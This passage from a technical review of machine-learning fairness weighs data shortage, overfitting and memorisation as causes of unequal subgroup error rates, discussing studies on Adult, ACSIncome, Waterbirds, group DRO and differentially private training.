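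Estimating the floor is a bigger problem, because at practical sample sizes the error that more data would remove is often most of the total. Chen and colleagues showed this on simulated data with known noise, where extrapolating from different sample sizes gave different floors. Two groups' curves can also cross twice, so the group with the higher error at 1,000 rows may not have the higher error at 10,000 or at a million.

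### More rows on Adult

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 32,561 rows of Adult, with sex as the group and random forests as the model. They left sex out of the features. In a single split with 80% of the rows in the training set, the forest had these error rates, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 38.8% ± 2.6 | 44.8% ± 6.4 |
| False positive rate | 11.1% ± 1.1 | 3.3% ± 0.8 |

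The forest missed more of the high-earning women, and it placed more of the low-earning men above the threshold. The interval for women's false negatives is wide because the test set included only about 240 high-earning women.

They then fitted forests to training sets of different sizes, averaging over 50 random splits. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, the disparity in false negative rates fell by 40%. From curves fitted to these results, they estimated that unlimited data would leave disparities of about 4 percentage points in the false negative rate and 8 in the false positive rate. Comparing these estimates with the 6.0 and 7.8 points in the table suggests that more rows could remove about a third of the remaining disparity in false negatives and none of the disparity in false positives.

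The rest may come from noise. Chen and colleagues estimated the noise for each sex with three methods. The nearest-neighbour method, which checks whether people with similar features have the same outcome, put the noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. The upper estimates were higher for men under all three methods, but the levels are unreliable. Another method gave men an upper bound of 4%, below the nearest-neighbour lower bound of 10%, so at least one of these bounds must be wrong.

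Missing features, rather than too few examples, may also explain some of the disparity in false negatives. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other jobs, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

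Their best example of a shortage of examples comes from book reviews. They predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. The squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Adding more reviews in the same proportions lowered both errors but left a difference. They then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

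The fitted floors for the two kinds of review were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that noise plays little part in the disparity. But floors that low would mean that a model trained on enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly from the text, which is hard to believe. This is a reason to be cautious about the extrapolated floors for Adult too. The experiment with added reviews is stronger evidence because it does not depend on extrapolation.

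### A group's own rows and everyone else's

In a pooled model, rows from other groups also help. Chen and colleagues noticed this on Adult, where separate models for men and women had higher error rates for both. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore add a term for the total number of training rows, n:

Error(g) = a(g) × n(g)^(−p(g)) + b(g) × n^(−q(g)) + δ(g).

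The first term roughly covers what the model can learn only from the group's own members, and the second covers what it can learn from anyone. For a linear model with shared coefficients and a separate intercept for each group, they show that the first term is proportional to 1/n(g), as we would expect from the leverage result.

They fitted this curve to random forests on Adult, again with sex as the group and left out of the features. They also fitted it to neural networks that look at photographs of animals and vehicles and predict whether the subject travels by air or by land:

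| Data and group | a | p (own rows) | b | q (all rows) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Adult, men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Photographs, animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.001 |
| Photographs, vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.001 |

(Rolf and colleagues write the coefficients as squares, σ² and τ², and list values for σ and τ. Women's error comes out at a realistic level only if the listed values are already the squares, so the table treats them that way.)

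On the photographs, only a group's own images mattered, and doubling them removed about 30% of the removable error. On the Adult dataset, by contrast, the fitted curve gives women an error of about 6.9% when the training data include 5,000 women and 5,000 men. Adding another 5,000 women lowers that error by only 0.12 percentage points, and a third of the reduction comes from the larger total amount of training data.

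Women's exponent of 0.018 is so small that halving the first term would take about 50 quadrillion times as many women. The term is therefore effectively constant, and most of it could equally have been part of δ, whose standard deviation for women is 5 points. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into individual parameters, since many combinations fit the data about equally well.

Their theory still gives a good argument for collecting more data on minorities. If the groups differ only in size, with the same a and p, the training set that minimises error over the whole population contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. For a minority that is 5% of the population, with p at 0.5, the best share is about 12%. An extra minority row helps fewer people but lowers their error rate more. In practice, the fitted exponents differ between groups, and the recommended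 shares can be very unstable. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each one to plan a dataset of 40,000. The recommended share for one of the two genres ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation for why a group's own training examples matter much more in some cases than in others. They fine-tuned pretrained neural networks on images or text, varying a group's share of the data from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data included only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. They argue that a group's share matters when the pretrained network already represents the group's members differently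 from everyone else. This resembles the contrast between shared and separate coefficients in linear models.

### Taking rows away

A direct test of the data-shortage view is to remove some of a group's rows from the training data and see whether its errors rise. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for logistic regression on several datasets, with the test data unchanged and the group label excluded from the features. The table gives the disparity in false negative rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The disadvantaged group had the higher rate in every case.

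| Data and disadvantaged group | None removed | 20% removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 8 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| American Community Survey (employment), non-White people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data. That seems right for groups of this size, but removing 80% of the women from Adult's training data still leaves about 2,500. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a training set of 1,000 rows included about 330 women, fewer than 40 of them high earners. Both results are consistent with a learning curve that is steep for the first few hundred rows and nearly flat after a few thousand. None of these census tests involved a group as small as "Other" in Adult, which has roughly 235 training rows.

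The jump when the last women are removed from the training data may occur because the model can learn about some features only from women's rows. For example, the Adult dataset records each person's position in the household, and without women the model has almost no data on wives.

When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, the disparity rose from 8 to 21 points. Removing every woman from the training data raised it by about the same amount. Collecting more rows with the same faulty labels would therefore probably help very little.

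### Adding rows from somewhere else

The learning curve describes the effect of adding rows from the same population. Developers who run out of such rows often add data from another state or hospital. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) argue in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that this can make a model worse for the people it was meant to serve.

They tested this by predicting income in South Dakota from American Community Survey data. They started with 4,000 training rows from South Dakota and added 12,000 from California. Accuracy on new South Dakotans fell by 2.5 percentage points for logistic regression, 2.6 for gradient-boosted trees, 2.7 for neural networks and 3.5 for a nearest-neighbour method. The lowest accuracy for any racial group fell by 2.3 to 3.5 points. Only XGBoost, another version of boosted trees, had no significant loss.

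The Californian rows probably reduced variance but added bias, by pulling the model towards the way features relate to income in California. Bias largely cancels out of the gap between training and test error, so an auditor could see that gap shrink among South Dakotans while their test error rose.

Defenders of the data-shortage view can reply that this changed the kind of data as well as the amount. Chen and colleagues had recommended drawing new rows from the original distribution, and Shen and colleagues' results support that recommendation. When the training set was 75% Californian from the start and grew from 4,000 to 16,000 rows in fixed proportions, accuracy rose for every model, both overall and for the worst-off group. Adding South Dakota rows from later years to the original 4,000 gave the best results, although rows from Louisiana in the same year were nearly as good.

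This is consistent with the learning curve, but it doesn't show that more data makes errors more equal. As the South Dakota data grew, before any Californian rows were added, the disparity between the best-off and worst-off racial groups fell from 17.0 to 13.6 points for XGBoost but hardly changed for some of the other models. The extra rows helped every group, including the worst-off.

A developer who can't get more data from the same population needs a way to tell which other sources will help and which will hurt. In a skin-cancer example from Rolf and colleagues, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the model's probability of ranking a malignant image above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

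Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used intensive care records from 12 US hospitals to look for a general rule about which added data helps. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. On average, the best source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Sources with a higher proportion of Black patients were not reliably better for them, nor were sources whose Black patients resembled those at the original hospital.

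Accuracy tended to improve when the added data brought the share of positive predictions in a group closer to the true share. This is partly arithmetic, because a model whose share of positive predictions is 10 percentage points too high must misclassify at least 10% of the group. Some of the variation between sources is also likely to be chance. At one hospital, extra data from elsewhere raised accuracy for Black and White patients but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Only about 5% of that hospital's patients were in that category, or roughly 20 in a test set of 400, so one more mistake would lower the group's accuracy by about 5 points.

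## The view that the model fits its training data too closely

On this view, the gaps between training and test error become large and unequal across subgroups because the model fits its training rows too closely. Developers often can't collect more rows, but if the fitting method is part of the problem, they may be able to shrink the gaps without them, by limiting the model's capacity or changing what training minimises. Most of the evidence comes from image and text classifiers that fit every training example, and their gaps are far larger than those of the census networks in Naidu's experiments.

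Sagawa and colleagues make an influential case that the model fits its training data too closely. Their waterbird classifier labeled every training photograph correctly but only 60.0% of the test photographs in its worst group, and they tried to raise that figure without adding photographs.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training rows, so a group with 1% of the rows carries 1% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks only at whichever group has the highest average loss:

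Choose the model that minimises max over g of TrainLoss(g),

where TrainLoss(g) is the average loss over group g's training rows. A model with a low worst-group loss also has a low loss on any mixture of the groups, since no mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group. The developer has to know which group each training row belongs to, but the finished model doesn't need group labels.

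The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues use keeps a weight for each group, with all the weights adding up to one. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and then a random training row from that group.
2. Calculate the model's loss on the row, and multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the row, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

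If two groups' losses stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 and the step size were 0.1, 50 rows from each group would move their weights from 50% each to about 88% and 12%. In practice the losses change as the model adjusts, and the weights shift towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. The extra work adds less than 5% to the running time.

A simpler method, reweighting, gives each group a fixed weight in inverse proportion to its size. With the best settings for each method, test accuracy in the worst waterbird group was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On a text task, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Some groups are easier to fit than others, so fixed weights can give a small group too much weight and the rest too little.

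### When the model fits every row

Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve once a network fits all its training data, because the worst group's training loss is already close to its minimum. If a group makes up a share s of the training rows and the average loss over all rows is L, the group's own average loss can't exceed L/s. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 1.2%, so an overall average loss of 0.0001 limits their average training loss to about 0.009. Training loss can also be equally low for a network that recognises waterbirds and for one that recognises water and has memorised the 56 exceptions.

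Sagawa and colleagues tested this with networks that were standard in 2019, on three datasets: Waterbirds (the bird dataset), CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of its 206,175 training pairs, the smallest group is the 1,521 in which the second sentence follows from the first but contains a word such as "never".

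They trained each network with the usual settings until it fitted nearly every example. They then tried two kinds of regularisation. One was a penalty on large coefficients, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. The other was early stopping, which for the image networks meant a single pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in the worst-performing group, in per cent:

| Data and setting | Ordinary training, training data | Ordinary training, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
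|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, usual | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

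With the usual settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it gained 17 points even though both networks fitted every training image. The two objectives have nearly the same set of best solutions, but training can still reach different solutions within that set, so a gain like this is possible.

Once regularisation prevented a perfect fit, group DRO did much better than ordinary training on all three datasets. When a network can't fit every example, ordinary training leaves the errors in the rare groups, where they hardly affect the average, while group DRO does not. But the strong penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

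The ordinary-training columns count against judging a model by its gap. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty narrowed the worst group's gap from 40 points to about 14 (assuming the same group did worst on both sets of data), but that group's test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. With early stopping, the gap was under half a point, but the network misclassified 93% of the worst group's test images while averaging 93.8% test accuracy overall.

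This is the same trade-off as in the ridge regression example. Overfitting seems to explain the large gaps in these networks, but narrowing the gaps helped the worst group only when the training objective also protected that group.

### Correcting for group size

Even with group DRO and the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. If the worst test accuracy, 84.6%, belongs to the smallest group, that group's training accuracy must have been 100%, and the worst training accuracy in the table, 97.5%, must belong to another group. Subtracting one worst-group figure from the other gives 12.9 points, but this would compare two different groups. To measure a group's gap, an auditor needs that group's accuracy on both the training and test data.

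To allow for unequal gaps, Sagawa and colleagues add a rough estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

Choose the model that minimises max over g of [TrainLoss(g) + C/√n(g)].

The developer uses the same constant C for every group and chooses it by trying values on validation data, a separate set of rows for comparing settings. With C = 2, the correction adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,500. Training then pushes the small group's loss below the large group's. In the disparity identity, the developer accepts a training disparity in the small group's favour to cancel the difference in gaps.

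On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best. It raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the smaller groups did better than the larger ones. On CelebA, where the penalty had already made the gaps more alike, the correction raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

The correction uses the square root of group size because worst-case bounds do. Like those bounds, it ignores what a small group gains from other groups' data. In the least squares example with fully shared coefficients, it would favour the minority even though both groups have the same gap. A developer could set C to zero there, but no single C suits a dataset in which one small group shares its coefficients with the majority and another does not.

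Choosing C also requires validation data from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues built a Waterbirds validation set with each kind of bird split equally between land and water backgrounds, and acknowledge that tuning would be noisier on a set as skewed as the training data. If a developer set aside a fifth of Adult's training rows for validation, about 47 of them would describe people in the "Other" race group, so a single mistake would change that group's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

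Developers also may not have recorded the attribute that matters. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced sex with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those original groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty.

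### Larger models

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied the size of the model instead of the penalty, and used reweighting throughout. On CelebA, their narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As they widened the network, its training error fell to zero and its average test error also fell, but its worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regressions to varying numbers of features computed from the images. The best model used 90 features and misclassified 17.7% of its worst group in training and 26.6% in testing. Every model with zero training error misclassified at least 42.4% of the worst group's test images.

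Their explanation depends on how many rows the model has to memorise under each solution. If 50 of 1,000 training rows come from a minority, a rule based on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, fits the other 950 and leaves 50 to memorise. A rule based on a genuine but noisier feature might be wrong about 16% of all rows, leaving 160 to memorise. Memorising a row requires larger coefficients, and training tends to favour small ones, so the model learns the shortcut. It then gets new members of the minority wrong, because it has memorised only those in the training data. If 300 of the 1,000 rows came from the minority, the genuine feature would require less memorising than the shortcut.

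Reweighting can't undo this once a linear model separates the training rows perfectly. Training without a penalty approaches the perfect solution with the widest margin between the classes. Multiplying some rows' losses by ten changes neither the set of perfect solutions nor their margins, so reweighted and ordinary training lead to the same model.

Large models did worse than small ones only on certain kinds of data. In simulations with 3,000 rows, 90% of them from the majority group, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, a large model did best.

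This led Sagawa and colleagues to discard data, a remedy that is hard to square with the data-shortage view. They cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, keeping 3.4% of the images, and trained a large network on what remained. Its worst-group test error was 15.1%, against 25.6% for the narrow network trained on everything, and the two had almost the same average error. If the large network fitted all its training images, as such networks usually do, the gap between its training and test error on the worst group was about 15 points, slightly more than the narrow network's 13, so choosing the model with the smaller gap would have meant choosing the one with the higher worst-group test error.

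### Fairness constraints that hold only in training

Another way to change the objective is to require a small training disparity. If a constraint makes two groups' training errors equal, then by the disparity identity their test disparity equals the difference between their gaps. The constraint therefore equalizes errors on new people only to the extent that the two gaps are similar.

Laakom and colleagues measure this kind of failure for demographic parity. Let D be the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups. Then

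Fairness generalisation error = average of [D on a fresh sample − D on the training sample],

where the average is over many training samples and the models fitted to them. On COMPAS, some of the fairness methods had twice the fairness generalisation error of ordinary training.

A model with a larger generalisation error can still have a smaller disparity on new people. Suppose D rises from 10 points in training to 12 on new people under ordinary training, and from 1 point to 5 under a constraint. The constrained model has twice the generalisation error but less than half the disparity on new people. The definition also counts some sampling noise, because D is an absolute value and chance differences in either direction raise it. If a model predicts reoffending for exactly half of all men and half of all women, D would still average about 6 points in a fresh sample of 200 men and 50 women.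 A method that had forced D to zero in training would seem to have overfitted by that amount.

In their theory, the limit on this error grows with how much the model reveals about its training rows and with the imbalance between groups. The imbalance term is 1/(n(0) + 2) + 1/(n(1) + 2), where n(0) and n(1) are the two groups' row counts. With 1,000 training rows, this sum is 2.7 times as large for groups of 900 and 100 as for two groups of 500. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as high-earning women.

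A theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* contains almost the same factor. If p(0) and p(1) are the groups' shares of the population, then

Average |population disparity − training disparity| ≤ [1/p(0) + 1/p(1)] × √[(κ + ln 2)/(2n)],

where κ is a limit on the mutual information between the model and its training rows' features and group labels. The factor in front is 4 for two equal groups and about 101 when one group is 1% of the population.

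The bound can be very loose for rare groups. Even with κ at zero, a developer would need about 8.8 million rows, over five times as many as ACSIncome has, to bring it down to 2 points for the 1% group. But a model with κ at zero does not depend on its training rows at all, so the two disparities differ only by sampling error, and tens of thousands of rows would normally be enough. For a rare group with share p, the bound grows in proportion to 1/p, while sampling error grows only in proportion to 1/√p.

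Laakom and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, which was to draw half the rows in each small training batch from each group. On COMPAS, with 2,500 training rows, this cut the test disparity between men and women from 9.8 points to 0.8 for one fairness method but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for another. On Adult, with 20,000 rows, the disparity fell from 2.6 points to 0.7 for both methods. It's less clear that balancing works by reducing overfitting. A disparity caused by overfitting should shrink as rows are added, but without balancing, the disparities on Adult hardly changed between 7,500 and 20,000 rows.

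The most direct evidence on census data comes from *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025). They trained small networks on 14,333 ACSIncome rows from Oklahoma, limiting the difference in average loss between White and non-White people, and tested them on 1,792 other rows. Two of the four constrained algorithms met the limit in training but drifted slightly to one side of it on the test data.

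The following figures, averaged over ten runs, compare ordinary training with the constrained algorithm that did best on an index of equalised odds. The index is zero when both groups have the same false positive and false negative rates.

| | Index, training | Index, test | Error, training | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.124 | 0.155 | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Constrained training | 0.091 | 0.108 | 20.8% | 22.3% |

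The index rose on new data under both methods, and part of the rise is probably noise from the smaller test set. The advantage of constrained training grew slightly, but the constraint also raised test error by 1.4 points. In this case, the constraint was less effective on new people but still worth having.

In a harder test, Kliachkin and colleagues used Virginia data and five categories of marital status. One network, which had a penalty for unequal losses instead of a strict limit, met the target for all five categories in training. As training continued, however, it missed the target for divorced people on the test data. Three strictly constrained algorithms stayed within the limits.

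### From images to census tables

Each group in the image experiments is defined by an attribute and the correct label. Blond men are the men whose correct label is "blond", so their error rate is the false negative rate for men. The nearest equivalent in census data is a group such as high-earning women or high-earning Black people, rather than all women or all Black people. The Adult census dataset has about 500 Black high earners, roughly 1% of its rows, which is close to the share of blond men in CelebA.

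But income is much harder to predict from a few columns than hair colour is from a photograph. Many high earners in Adult closely resemble low earners on the recorded features. A logistic regression or a small network can't reach zero training error on such data, so group DRO could still change the model, but Naidu's small gaps suggest there is little overfitting for it to remove. Fully grown trees fit almost every row, but group DRO in its usual form can't train them because it needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's coefficients.

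Group DRO may also protect the wrong people if a developer defines the groups by sex alone. In Adult, logistic regression misclassifies about 7% of women and, by implication, about 19% of men. Group DRO would therefore give most of its weight to men, who already supply two thirds of the rows, and would not specifically help the high-earning women whom models often misclassify as low earners.

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) is the largest comparison on tabular data, covering 17 types of model, eight datasets and more than 340,000 configurations. It divided each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex. Ordinary tree-based models matched or beat group DRO and the fairness methods in almost every comparison. On ACSIncome, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO both overall and in the worst group. A fairness or robust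 method had the best worst-group accuracy in two cases, one of them on Adult, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Gardner and colleagues compared accuracy rather than gaps, but their result supports part of the overfitting view. On census data, the fitting method matters for the worst-off group, but choosing a type of model that suits tabular data helps that group more than training an ordinary neural network for the worst case.

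Group DRO did far better in one experiment on Adult. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 8% for ordinary training, 56% for group DRO and 61% for a new variant. But the researchers made the distribution of education differ between the training and test data, so the improvement reflects robustness to a different population as well as to rare groups. An accuracy of 8% suggests that they defined the groups partly by income, since predicting "below $50,000" for everyone is right for more than two thirds of men, of women and of each main race group.

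Newer methods for tables can predict poorly for small groups without fitting the training data closely in the usual sense. TabPFN is a network trained in advance on artificial tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts each new row by giving weights to the rows in that table. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated a table with two majority groups of 45% each and two minorities of 5% each. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was about 31% in the worst. When predicting for a typical minority member, TabPFN gave 23% of the weight to rows from the same group, compared with 97% for a typical majority member.

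Kim and colleagues then used group DRO to adjust about 0.016% of the network's parameters (8,320), estimating the groups by clustering similar rows. After the adjustment, the typical minority member's own group received 56% of the weight. The method also raised average worst-group accuracy on ACSIncome. TabPFN's difficulty in the simulation looks more like the bias of a pooled model than like memorisation. Before the adjustment, rows from other groups largely determined the predictions for minority members, and a stronger penalty on close fitting would probably not have helped those members.

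## The view that close fitting can serve small groups

Limiting how closely a model fits its training data can also make its predictions worse for a small group. On this view, some members of small groups are so unlike everyone else that a model can learn about people like them only by fitting their individual rows in the training data. The group's test error can then be lowest when the gap between its training and test error is large. The theory comes from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which tries to explain why the most accurate image classifiers of the time fitted nearly every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

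### Rows that appear only once

The argument has five steps:

1. A population contains many types of people or images. A few types are common, and a long tail of others are rare.
2. For many rare types, the model can't predict the outcome until it has seen an example.
3. In a training sample of n rows, some types appear exactly once. Some of these make up about 1/n of the population, so they will turn up again among new cases. Others are so rare that they will practically never recur.
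4. A single row looks the same in either case, so the learner can't fit the useful rows and skip the useless ones.
5. Fitting a useless row does almost no harm, because hardly any new case resembles it. Skipping a useful row costs accuracy on its whole type. The learner therefore does best to fit them all.

The same reasoning applies to mislabelled rows. If the label on a single row is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should fit it, even though some of the labels it fits will be wrong.

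In a hypothetical group with 200 training rows, common types make up 60% of the group, and the model predicts them perfectly. Another 20% belong to 40 rare types, each with 0.5% of the group, and all members of a type have the same outcome. The last 20% are one-offs. For any type the model hasn't fitted, its predictions are no better than a coin toss. On average, about 15 of the 40 rare types appear once in the training data, another 15 never appear, and the rest appear more than once. The training data also contain about 40 one-offs, which brings the number of single rows to about 55. Fitting a single row improves predictions on new data only for the 15 that belong to rare types.

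| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every row | 0% | 13.7% | 13.7 points |
| Refuses to fit single rows | 13.7% | 17.4% | 3.7 points |

Refusing to fit single rows narrows the gap by 10 points and raises the test error by 3.7. Feldman proves a general version:

Extra test error ≥ τ × (number of single rows that the model gets wrong).

The extra error is relative to the best possible learner, and τ is the expected population share of a type that appeared exactly once. In the example, τ is 0.135% and the model gets about 27 single rows wrong, which again gives 3.7 points.

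Limiting how closely a model fits its training rows can raise test error more for a group with fewer rows. Feldman works out a case with ten possible labels and 5,000 types, in which the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. One group has 50,000 training rows. Another has 10,000, with types of its own that follow the same pattern. If including a row in training can raise the model's chance of classifying that row correctly by at most 50 percentage points, the limit adds at least 1.5 points to the larger group's test error and 3.5 points to the smaller group's.

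Feldman defines memorisation as this rise in the chance of a correct answer. It is closely related to Efron's self-influence, which compares the two possible outcomes for a row instead of its presence and absence. Averaged over all rows, memorisation equals the expected gap, ignoring the tiny effect of training on one row fewer. The same reasoning holds within a group, so a cap on memorisation also caps every group's expected gap.

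In practice, a developer may have some clues about which single rows to trust. *APEX* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noisy examples behave differently during training from unusual but valid ones. The developer could use such differences to fit fewer of the noisy rows.

### What memorised images contribute

Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining the model many times without each training example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the training images. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. The same comparison shows how much each training image helps the networks classify each test image.

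On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation of at least 30 points. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. If memorising these images didn't help the network classify new ones, removing them should have lowered accuracy very little.

The results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, match the theory more closely. Feldman and Zhang searched for memorised training images that clearly helped with a particular test image. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the 888 images.

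Some of these pairs are near-duplicates or photographs from a single session, so the test image was hardly new. Almost all the strongest pairs were of this kind, but over 80% of the pairs were weaker. Removing an image also removes everything the network learned from it, including anything the image has in common with others.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, suppressed memorisation without removing any images. They gave each training image an extra label at random and added a second output to the network that tried to predict it. This output can succeed only if the network's internal features identify individual images, so they penalised the network when it did. The effect depended on the data:

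| Training data | Effect of the penalty on test images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, all images | Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5% |
| ImageNet with wrong labels added | Accuracy rose substantially |
| Small subsets of ImageNet | No gain in accuracy |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy fell |
| ImageNet with many rare classes | Network could no longer recognise the rare classes |

Memorisation therefore seems to help when examples are scarce and to hurt when labels are wrong. The gain on the full ImageNet is harder to interpret, because the penalty applied only to the network's last layer, and memorisation increased in some earlier layers. Penalising every layer suppressed memorisation in all of them but did not improve accuracy.

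### Limiting any one person's influence

Naidu's differentially private networks had smaller gaps on ACSIncome because private training caps each row's influence on the model and adds noise. Feldman's argument implies that this should lower accuracy most for small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found this pattern in several tasks. When they trained a network to classify faces by gender using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned people. It also lowered accuracy more for tweets in African-American English when they made up 1,000 of 61,000 training tweets.

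In a more controlled test, they used images of handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s in training to 500, compared with about 6,000 for each other digit. The table compares the 8s with the 2s:

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private | 77% | 98% |

Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with the cap alone and 93% with the noise alone. Most of the loss in accuracy came from combining the two. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and each produced a large correction to the model. The cap shrank these corrections enough for the noise to swamp them.

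This result supports Feldman's argument less than it may seem to. His argument concerns rare types that each appear once, whereas the five hundred images all show the same digit. The private network was also still far from a good solution when training ended. It had failed to learn what 8s have in common, which is a different problem from being unable to memorise exceptions.

Group size was also not the only factor. Reptiles were a fairly small class in a set of nature photographs, but the private model still recognised them well. Later theory is consistent with this. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces the unequal loss of performance to the cap, each group's share of the data and differences in the size of the groups' features. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that examples are vulnerable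 because they are atypical, not simply because they belong to an infrequent category.

### Larger models and minority groups

A different argument for close fitting concerns model size. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied a majority and a minority whose features have the same distribution. In each group, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, but the weights differ between groups. The model is a network with N neurons. Its first layer stays at random values, and training fits only the weights on the neurons' outputs, by least squares. Once N exceeds the number of training rows, many solutions fit every row exactly, and training yields the one with the smallest output weights.

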